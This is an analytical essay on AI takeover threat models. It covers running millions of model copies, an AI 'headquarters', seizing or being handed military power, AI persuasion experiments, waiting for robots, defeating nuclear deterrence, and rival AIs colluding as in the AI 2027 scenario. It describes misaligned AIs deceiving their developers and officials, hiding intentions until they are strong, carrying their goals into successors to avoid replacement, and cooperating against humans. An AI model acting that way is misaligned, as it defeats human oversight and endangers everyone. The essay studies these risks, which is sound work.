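The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level model takes 10³⁰ operations to train and that a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. If its developer then spends as much computing on running copies as it spent on training, it gets

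10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million copies running for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and could research how to run more copies on each chip, so he expects their number to keep growing.

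Both inputs are guesses adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra. Her central estimate of the computing power needed to run a human-level model was ten times higher, and using it would cut the number of copies to about 32 million if nothing else changed. The calculation also assumes that chips run models as efficiently as they train them, that each copy can do the work of a skilled remote employee, and that the developer can pay for all this computing after an expensive training run. When a reader questioned the last assumption, Karnofsky replied that a developer whose speculative project had worked could probably raise the same amount again.

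The result depends heavily on the size of the training run. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If training a human-level model took only 10²⁶ operations and running it still took 10¹⁴ per second, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies for a year, comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than a nation. A developer could run many more, because it owns far more computing power than one training run uses. It is therefore better to count the chips a system could use and divide their total operations per second by the number one copy needs.

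Rivals can run copies too. If the leader has 300 million copies and two competitors have 200 million each, the competitors together outnumber the leader. Karnofsky answers that AIs from different developers might cooperate against people. The number of copies alone therefore supports the coordinated scenario better than the unilateral one, unless one developer controls most of the chips or its model does most of the world's work.

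If people realised what the AIs were doing, they could shut down or attack the places where most of the servers are. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to seek a "headquarters", a site where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies could rent one for them, or the AIs could pretend to work for their developer while using its servers for themselves. They might also make a deal with a government that would protect the site. They could then build robots and weapons until other countries hesitated to attack.

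Building the headquarters is the step outsiders are most likely to notice, because a growing industrial site needs workers, deliveries and a lot of electricity. But until the weapons appeared, they might think it belonged to an ordinary company with an unusually good trading strategy.

### A company commander's objections

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now works at the research organisation GovAI, thinks these stories underestimate armies. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he considers three ways an AI could take military power: seizing existing weapons, building its own, or getting armed forces to stand down through threats, extortion or persuasion. It could also combine them.

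His main objection to the first is that people operate most military equipment, guard it and keep it off the internet. As one company commander among hundreds, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they fully controlled the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Even its "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, and crews have to launch them.

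An AI could seize such a force only after the military had replaced much of this equipment with autonomous weapons, and armed forces change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that the Army took twelve years to introduce a new fitness test.

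Building a new arsenal would take automated factories or enough people willing to do the manufacturing. Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. If a plan has six independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a 12 per cent chance. But this calculation underestimates the chances of a planner with alternatives. If there is a second, independent way to complete each step, also with a 70 per cent chance, each step succeeds 91 per cent of the time and the whole plan 57 per cent. The steps are also not fully independent, because an AI skilled enough to complete the hardest one would probably manage most of the others.

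Steckler is most convincing about a sudden seizure of today's weapons, because crewed, offline equipment blocks that. But an army that still has its helicopters can run short of fuel, spare parts and reliable orders, some of which depend on networks. His three approaches also leave out attacks that avoid soldiers altogether. Sable, for example, makes people ill and then becomes indispensable to their survival, so helicopters that can't be hacked are of little use against it.

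### Armed forces that hand over the work

Khursheed and Turner replied in August 2026 that armed forces are handing military powers to AI themselves, so an AI would not have to seize those powers. American policy is moving that way. The White House wants the military to adopt AI aggressively, and the Pentagon has ordered it to become an "AI-first" force.

The best current example is Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps the US military find and process targets. According to Steckler's Carnegie paper, image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. After Maven added Anthropic's Claude, the number rose to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Claude also reportedly played some part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though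 its exact role is unclear.

Those 13,000 strikes average about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 targets a day that the system could process. AI has sped up the choice of targets much more than the rest of the operation, in which people still plan missions and fly aircraft. Maven gives an AI some influence over what thousands of armed people believe about their enemy, although it doesn't put Claude in command of a bomber. Officers who have to approve hundreds of targets a day can't check each one very carefully, so a misaligned system in that position could mislead an army long before it had the power to give orders.

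AI systems are gaining direct control of weapons more slowly. Russia and Ukraine build millions of uncrewed vehicles a year, but Steckler reports that the vast majority are far from autonomous. A growing number trail fibre-optic cables back to their pilots because the enemy jams radio signals. The best object-recognition models that fit on these vehicles perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about a scene are still too slow for combat.

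Other analysts also see organisations as the main cause of delay. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, and denies that ethical rules are responsible. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, where physical logistics don't slow an AI down.

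These obstacles could weaken quickly in a crisis. Steckler thinks a total war with an equal opponent would reduce most of them, but not all. To mass-produce autonomous drones, the United States would still need far more manufacturing capacity, and it would have to replace Chinese parts that have no alternatives yet. The handover would therefore probably go fastest when two great powers fear each other, and each might then trust its AI more than it should.

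### What the persuasion experiments measured

Sable, Karnofsky's AIs and Steckler's third approach all rely on getting people to do things for an AI, and researchers have begun to measure how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main one, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI moved opinion about 13 points more than a non-political chat did, and untrained people moved it about 5 points more. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it about 8 points more, even though they chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes.

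The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In a separate experiment with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

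Everyone in those experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an AI that had to wait for a relevant moment to persuade people. They built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 Americans for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

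Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, though the first is too small to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 per cent of users still never saw the subject mentioned.

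Covert persuasion can work, however, when people bring up the subject themselves. In an earlier test, the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that, with some of them, secretly took a favourable view of it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. An officer who asks an AI to assess a threat has already brought up the subject, so the shortage of openings that protected Velez's volunteers might not protect military users.

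The two studies measured whether people agreed more with a policy or gave to a children's charity, which is very different from breaking the law for a machine or ignoring an order to fight. Average effects are also a poor guide to how many helpers an AI could find. If only one person in 10,000 would knowingly help, an AI that approached ten million people would get 1,000 helpers. The other 9,999,000 would refuse, and some would report it. Steckler's third approach is harder still, because the AI would have to win over particular commanders, who have colleagues and rivals watching them.

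### Waiting for robots

A system that cannot win with today's hardware could behave well until people have built what it needs. RAND warns that robots may spread by the million and that a software update could then make them serve a hostile AI. Businesses and armies would buy the robots because they are useful, so the AI wouldn't have to do anything suspicious. The Astral Codex Ten review calls this more believable than Sable's hacking and bioweapons, and predicts that investors will compete to build automated factories for the first superintelligence. Slow procurement would then only delay the takeover. Steckler replies that the delay is valuable because people will learn more about AI's dangers in the meantime.

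Rivals also gain from the delay. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula, waiting adds to the attack time *A*. Suppose robots become plentiful enough in six years and the nearest rival is four months behind. If nothing holds the rival back, by then it will have had a system as good as today's leader for five years and eight months. The leader would still have an advantage only if its abilities had grown faster than the rival's.

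The wait depends on how fast factories can multiply. If a takeover needs a thousand times as many robots as exist now, their number has to double about ten times. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work. At that pace, ten doublings take about ten years. At one doubling a month, they take about ten months, which is still longer than the leads of recent years, but a slightly bigger lead might last that long.

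The system also has to survive while it waits. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so a patient AI would have to pass its goals on to its successors, as Sable did, or keep a copy running somewhere else. If it expected to do neither, it might act early despite poor odds. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* notes that classic arguments about AI risk assume a system that could take over very easily, in many different ways. Without that assumption, the system faces a real trade-off between acting and waiting.

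Waiting could still favour a single system if one company's AI came to run most of the world's robots. Its rivals might have equally good models by then but control far fewer machines. If several companies supplied the robots, each with its own AI, waiting would leave the leader facing rivals with robots of their own. The share of robots that take software updates from the same developer is therefore a better guide to the danger of a unilateral takeover than the total number of robots.

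## Testing the route against nuclear deterrence

A system that ran most of the world's robots would still have to deal with nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 were on missiles or with aircraft, and more than 2,000 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. This is the hardest test for any claim to dominance, because a state that is losing a war in every other respect can still destroy the winner's cities. To dominate, the system would have to be able to prevent or survive retaliation by several states, not just one.

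A state is safe from nuclear conquest as long as it has a second-strike capability and its enemies believe enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 how much this protects even poor countries. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

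Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if second strikes remain possible. The winner might still gain a great deal, but this would fall short of a decisive advantage. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over that war, and a country with much better AI could win many wars of this kind.

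### What a disarming strike has to achieve

An attacker can escape retaliation by destroying the defender's weapons, by stopping the order to launch them, or by shooting them down in flight. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers in June, combines all three. The attacker must do the following at the same time:

1. prevent the defender from launching on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an attack and before anything has landed;
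2. find and destroy the submarines that carry nuclear missiles;
3. find and destroy the mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry missiles;
4. destroy the missile silos, each of which takes almost a direct hit;
5. intercept whatever the defender still manages to launch.

An attacker with better missile defence can leave the other steps less complete. Pimpale adds that leaders must overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Fallout from a Cold War strike would have killed tens of millions, but he thinks more accurate missiles could destroy their targets with much smaller warheads and reduce the deaths to tens of thousands.

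A strike on a rival's nuclear weapons is easiest in peacetime. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* notes that most weapons are then in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations the attacker knows. Only a few submarines are hidden at sea. China looks especially exposed because it probably stores nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads away from their launchers (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). But a state that fears a surprise attack can send out its missile trucks and submarines and keep them ready to fire. China is also developing an early-warning system and has a submarine on near-continuous patrol, possibly with warheads aboard.

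### Warning and command systems

Pimpale estimates that leaders need more than 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a counterstrike. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. AI could slow the defender further by finding flaws in its warning software, so that operators see nothing or distrust what they see. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess. He thinks an attack might delay retaliation long enough to help with the other steps.

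States have prepared for the loss of their command systems. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. The weapons are not on any network. Killing the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. If a British submarine commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, he opens a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered him to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same situation. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

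These arrangements make retaliation more certain but accidents more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely signalled an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Fully automatic retaliation would remove the chance for a person to make that judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects states to take more dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they have less confidence in their second strike. A leader could therefore make nuclear war more likely just by seeming close to being capable of a disarming strike.

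### The search for submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. Pimpale proposes radar satellites that look for wakes on the surface, laser satellites that can detect a submarine down to 200 metres, and underwater drones that follow each submarine once it is found. AI could combine the faint signals from all these sensors.

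Specialists are much more doubtful. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the proposed technologies and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar data would improve detection, and he expects that gain to be gradual. A summary of his work for a talk at MIT adds that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. One reason is that sensors and drones also protect submarines, and a navy can install them more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

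These forecasts may not hold if AI compresses decades of research into a few years, though sound would still fade and scatter in seawater. A Chinese institute says its AI system located submarines in about 95 per cent of computer simulations, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). Paul Schmitt, an expert on naval warfare, told DW that expecting a fully integrated system of this kind seems optimistic for now.

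Suppose the system worked equally well at sea. The United States has 14 missile submarines, of which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* counts 12 as operational, with around 1,000 warheads between them. If an attacker finds each of *n* submarines with probability *p*, and each search succeeds or fails independently of the others, it finds them all with probability *pⁿ*. For 12 submarines at 95 per cent, that is

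0.95¹² = 0.54,

so the attacker misses at least one submarine almost half the time. At 99 per cent, it finds all 12 with a probability of 89 per cent.

| Submarines at sea | Each found with 95% probability | Each found with 99% | Each found with 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% | 99% |
| 45 | 10% | 64% | 96% |

The first row could describe a country that keeps most of its submarines in port. The last row is roughly the combined fleet of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which an AI system might have to face if it had no state on its side. The attacker must also sink the submarines it finds. If it has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of the 12 and the same chance of sinking each one it finds, its chance of destroying them all falls to 29 per cent. One surviving American submarine would carry about 80 warheads.

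The result changes if the errors are not independent. Suppose they all have a single cause, such as a new hull coating that defeats the sensors. The attacker then finds every submarine in 95 cases out of 100 and none in the other five. Each submarine still has a 95 per cent chance of being found, but the chance of finding all 12 rises from 54 to 95 per cent. When the attacker fails, however, it faces the whole fleet rather than one or two survivors. If the sensors instead never miss more than one submarine at a time, the 12 separate 5 per cent risks add up to a 60 per cent chance of missing one, and the chance of finding them all drops to 40 per cent.

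Real errors would probably have common causes, because submarines of one class have similar hulls and the attacker would use the same software to look for them all. Common causes would improve the attacker's odds of complete success, which might tempt it to strike. But they also make the 95 per cent figure less trustworthy, since one secret countermeasure could invalidate the estimate for every submarine.

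An attacker cannot rehearse the real strike to find out whether it would work. It can practise on its own submarines, but it cannot sink an enemy's fleet as a test. Tracking that fleet in peacetime is a poor substitute, because the attacker's records omit any submarines it failed to detect. Testing malware on a real nuclear command network is dangerous, since the defender might mistake the test for the start of an attack. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a procedure fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 independent trials without a failure, and there have been no trials of a complete disarming strike.

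### Launchers, silos and missile defence

AI would help more with mobile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and anyone can find photographs of Chinese launchers on parade to train image recognition. If AI narrows the search area, the attacker also needs fewer warheads to cover it. But Lalwani and Winter-Levy list cheap countermeasures, including nets over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. Most of these measures don't require AI as good as the leader's.

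A state cannot hide its silos, so it protects them by reinforcing them with concrete and building many of them. China has built three large new silo fields. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though far fewer warheads. An attacker that doesn't know which silos hold armed missiles has to aim at all of them.

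Missile defence would have to improve enormously to stop the surviving missiles. The United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and each has about a 55 per cent chance of hitting, according to Pimpale. If the misses are independent, firing four at a warhead leaves a 4 per cent chance that it gets through. At that rate, the whole stock would cover 11 warheads, and decoys could use up some of the interceptors.

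Pimpale's case for change rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset a given amount of the other's spending. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so defence is more expensive than attack. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would be cheaper. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. After a tenfold reduction, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, and the leader would still need several interceptors for each warhead.

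Even a tenfold cost reduction is hard to derive from the company accounts he uses. At Rocket Lab and Firefly, two rocket companies, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which is possible. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

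Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space. A rival would see the network being built and could respond by building more missiles or using weapons that avoid it, such as nuclear torpedoes or bombs smuggled into the country. Goldstein and Salib mention a more desperate option, in which a state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile where it is stored, perhaps causing a nuclear winter. Missile defence could not prevent this because the bombs would never be launched.

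### How much time the defender has

Most of these countermeasures work if the defender has time to adopt them, so much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, because a defender only has to create doubt, while an attacker has to be almost certain that everything will work at once. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his term for this, a "fog of war machine".

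The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that a superintelligence could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that a similar plan, in which miniature drones block missile launch mechanisms, would leave potentially dozens of warheads working. But nobody can rule out a method that people have not thought of, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion. States may be temporarily vulnerable if AI improves faster than they can adapt. Winter-Levy notes that rivals would see a giant missile shield under construction but might not notice that an AI had become much better at analysing existing intelligence.

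Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. The leads measured so far are much shorter, so a follower could use its own AI to protect its forces long before the leader's satellites and interceptors were ready. The plan would work only if the lead had grown to several years or the leader could prepare the strike in months.

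The answer also depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that expects nuclear weapons mainly to buy time, concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China could use its own AI to improve its defences. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no AI industry, so it might be unable to use the time its weapons buy. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overpower. The leader might not have to attack any of them. It could use its wealth and conventional forces to win one concession after another, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. This would be risky because nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke one.

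People also disagree about how complete a strike has to be. Most academic theorists think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The answer depends on how much the attacker is willing to lose, so technology cannot settle the disagreement.

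### Can anyone deter an AI?

Nearly all of this literature is about states, which own territory and have citizens to protect. A misaligned AI would start with a serious handicap. Pimpale's attacker already has nuclear weapons, satellites and a navy, whereas the AI would have to control, deceive or defeat its own country's armed forces as well as everyone else's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Analysts assume that AI in nuclear command systems mainly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

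The system might get around this by persuading a government to attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. But a government that had relied on the AI for years might believe it. It would then help the AI that the attack couldn't be rehearsed, because nobody could test the claim before acting on it.

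A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that AI copies can be spread over many sites and restored from backup. An AI might therefore accept losing 99 per cent of its own side to retaliation if its enemies lost everything. The author agreed that an agent which can rebuild and cares mainly about the distant future would be willing to strike with a much smaller advantage.

But a backup is useless without a working computer, and *Lessons from the Cold War* notes that today's AI systems depend on data centres and power grids that people built. For now, an AI could lose almost everything in a retaliatory strike, so the threat could deter it if it understood this and cared about its future. The threat would weaken as the AI gained robots, power stations and chip factories that could survive a war.

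A threat also works only if its target is better off holding back. A government that refrains from attacking usually stays in power, but a misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it may lose everything whether or not it attacks.

Experiments give only indirect evidence on how AI systems respond to nuclear threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated crises in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none made a concession or withdrew. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to advise states in 76 escalation scenarios, and the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. No model recommended actual use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. When the researchers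 asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts.

Both studies used models older than the current ones, and those models represented real or imaginary states, with nothing of their own at stake. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would weigh its own destruction. But they give some reason to doubt that a threat that would restrain a human leader would reliably restrain an AI.

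A system could try to prevent the order to retaliate instead of surviving the retaliation. If it could mislead a government's advisers or make a real warning look like a false alarm, it would not have to find any submarines. Sealed letters and systems like Perimeter protect against the sudden loss of a government, but they were designed for nuclear attack. A British commander who still received normal broadcasts and orders from London would have no reason to open the letter, even if an AI had written the orders.

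Deterrence is weakest when nobody knows whom to strike. Satellites can detect where a missile was launched, but an engineered disease like the one in the Sable story may look natural or appear to come from another country. Even if investigators traced it to an AI, copies of that AI might be running in a dozen countries, including the one attacked. Few governments would bomb their own cities or an ally's to destroy a computer program, and the AI could predict that. It might also frame one nuclear power for an attack on another, though the war that followed could cut off its own electricity.

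## Whether rival AI systems would hold the leader back

An AI with copies in a dozen countries would be hard to target with a nuclear threat, but rival AI systems could resist it more directly. The leading companies are only a few months apart, so when one company's system becomes dangerous, its competitors should have systems almost as good. Those systems could spot intrusions or forged orders that people would miss. They could repair software before the leader's system attacked it, and help governments find the computers it was running on and switch them off. A system that foresaw this would expect to lose, so it wouldn't attack.

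Ajeya Cotra says people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. They will need it first in computer security and auditing, and eventually in national defence. She finds this prospect precarious because the protection is only as good as the AI that provides it. Rival systems must be able to see an attack coming and stop it, and their goals must lead them to do so.

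### Copying the leader's strategy

Paul Christiano gave this hope a precise form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a strategy that gains about as much. Flexible influence is anything, such as money, computers or allies, that its owner can later use for almost any purpose.

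Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people form 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as good at gaining influence, every group ends up with as much as the AI, so people keep 99 per cent. The AI may invent extraordinary ways to grow, but these don't help it overtake the other groups if they can all use the same methods.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and an extra move never hurts. This argument works only for the player who moves first. In the AI case, the follower has to copy the leader after the leader has already moved, which is a much weaker position.

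The assumption also holds only under demanding conditions. It compares groups of similar size, so it no longer applies once one system controls most of the world's chips. People need AI of comparable ability that really works for them. They also need time, because copying a strategy a week later doesn't help if it succeeds in a day. Some strategies aren't worth copying at all. If an AI threatens to release a disease, people can't counter with the same threat, because disease would not harm the AI as much as it would harm them.

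Christiano assumed the idea for the sake of argument, and in the discussion under his essay he described ways it could fail. People might not understand or care about the long-term future. They might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because that "seemed like a good idea at the time". Even if researchers learned how to align AI, plenty of people might not bother to.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, which a misaligned rival can exploit. He added that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that they wouldn't have to understand it, because they could tell their AI to gain influence and keep them in control of it, and the AI could use everything its rivals know about gaining influence. This answers the objection only if people can trust an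 AI to use power in ways they cannot follow in detail, which requires having already solved much of the alignment problem.

Wei Dai also pointed out that people who gave up on the assumption might try to get far enough ahead to stop anyone else from building a misaligned AI. That would mean seeking a decisive advantage of their own.

### When the gap is too wide

Cotra mainly worries that rival systems will stop being "almost as good" as the leader. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could make the other systems as inadequate a check on the leader as human institutions. She writes that if Anthropic were the leader, people might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect themselves from Claude.

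The police and the army would then depend on a single company. Cotra thinks if the company's AI were secretly loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Both could happen without a misaligned AI, because the people in charge might be the ones seeking power.

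How abruptly the gap opens also matters. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that the worst case is a sudden jump, such as an algorithm that multiplies a developer's effective computing power by 100. Whoever found it first could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else. If progress were smoother, rivals could at least learn from earlier, weaker versions of the leader's system.

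Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula implies that even a lead of months would be decisive if an attack took only days. They add that the lead should shrink as more developers enter the race.

### When attack is easier than defence

Equal systems might still fail to restrain each other if attacking is easier than defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is true of computer security when both sides spend little. The defender has to find nearly every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

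Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find. If each side finds one, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender fixes 95 and the attacker finds ten, the attacker has a 42 per cent chance of having found at least one that still works. That chance falls to 10 per cent if the defender fixes 99, and to zero if the defender fixes all 100. Plentiful AI labour could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, provided that defenders install the repairs and the repairs don't introduce new flaws.

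Attackers can have the advantage in one field and still lose the conflict, because strong defences in other fields can compensate. Cannons made castles much easier to capture, but Buterin doubts that war overall clearly favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. An AI system that can break into any computer still has to get past locked doors, offline equipment and people who check orders by telephone. But if one field offers a way to kill nearly everyone, as engineered disease might, good defences in the others would help little.

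### When the rivals form an alliance

Rival systems might also be able to stop the leader but choose to join it instead. The best-known story of such an alliance is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the race continues and humanity dies out.

The leader in *AI 2027* is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which starts three to nine months ahead of the others. China steals its model Agent-2 and gives it to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. The theft does not close the gap for long, and by August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. DeepCent then has 10 per cent of the world's computing power, while American companies have 70 per cent, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent. AI speeds up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent.

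In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old rate.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its goals are to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. Safety researchers notice suspicious signs and want to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. But the evidence is circumstantial, and their opponents argue that a pause would give up the American lead. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

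The successor, Agent-5, arrives in November and becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. China is now three months behind and offers large concessions for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning. By the end of the year, people have probably lost their last chance to regain control.

In 2028 only DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent-2 makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries let AI run special industrial zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year.

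In 2029 the two systems propose peace. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish but actually serves a compromise between the two systems' misaligned goals. It waits until its robots have spread across much of the world, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that it has let spread unnoticed.

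A shared successor, Consensus-1, is meant to solve the problem of trust between the two AIs. If one side cheats when 30 per cent of its machines already run Consensus-1, it has to fight those machines as well as all of the other side's. *AI 2027* acknowledges that nobody can yet build an AI that reliably carries out such a bargain. It expects this to become easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligent systems, so the scenario assumes that the two AIs have solved it even though their makers could not.

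This takeover is coordinated under Carlsmith's classification, and a single agent appears only after the two systems merge. The story therefore doesn't show that Agent-5 could have won alone. It also depends on both systems being misaligned. If DeepCent-2 had served the Chinese government, it could have told Beijing what Agent-5 was doing a year before the deal. The close race does damage even before the alliance forms, because fear of DeepCent is one reason the committee keeps Agent-4 running.

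### Buterin's reply and a later scenario

Buterin (2025) objects in *My response to AI 2027* that defences would improve along with weapons. He thinks measures against airborne infection could stop even measles from spreading, and continuous genetic sequencing of viruses would probably expose a "quiet-spreading biological weapon" before it reached everyone. He argues that a world that can build the scenario's very advanced technology by 2030 should also be able to install such protections widely.

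One objection is that AI would design those protections, and in *AI 2027* all the best AIs are in the alliance, so they could delay the work or deliver equipment that fails when it is needed. Buterin's argument is therefore much stronger for defences that people install early, with simpler tools, than for ones they expect a superintelligence to provide later. It would also be stronger if at least one leading system stayed outside the alliance.

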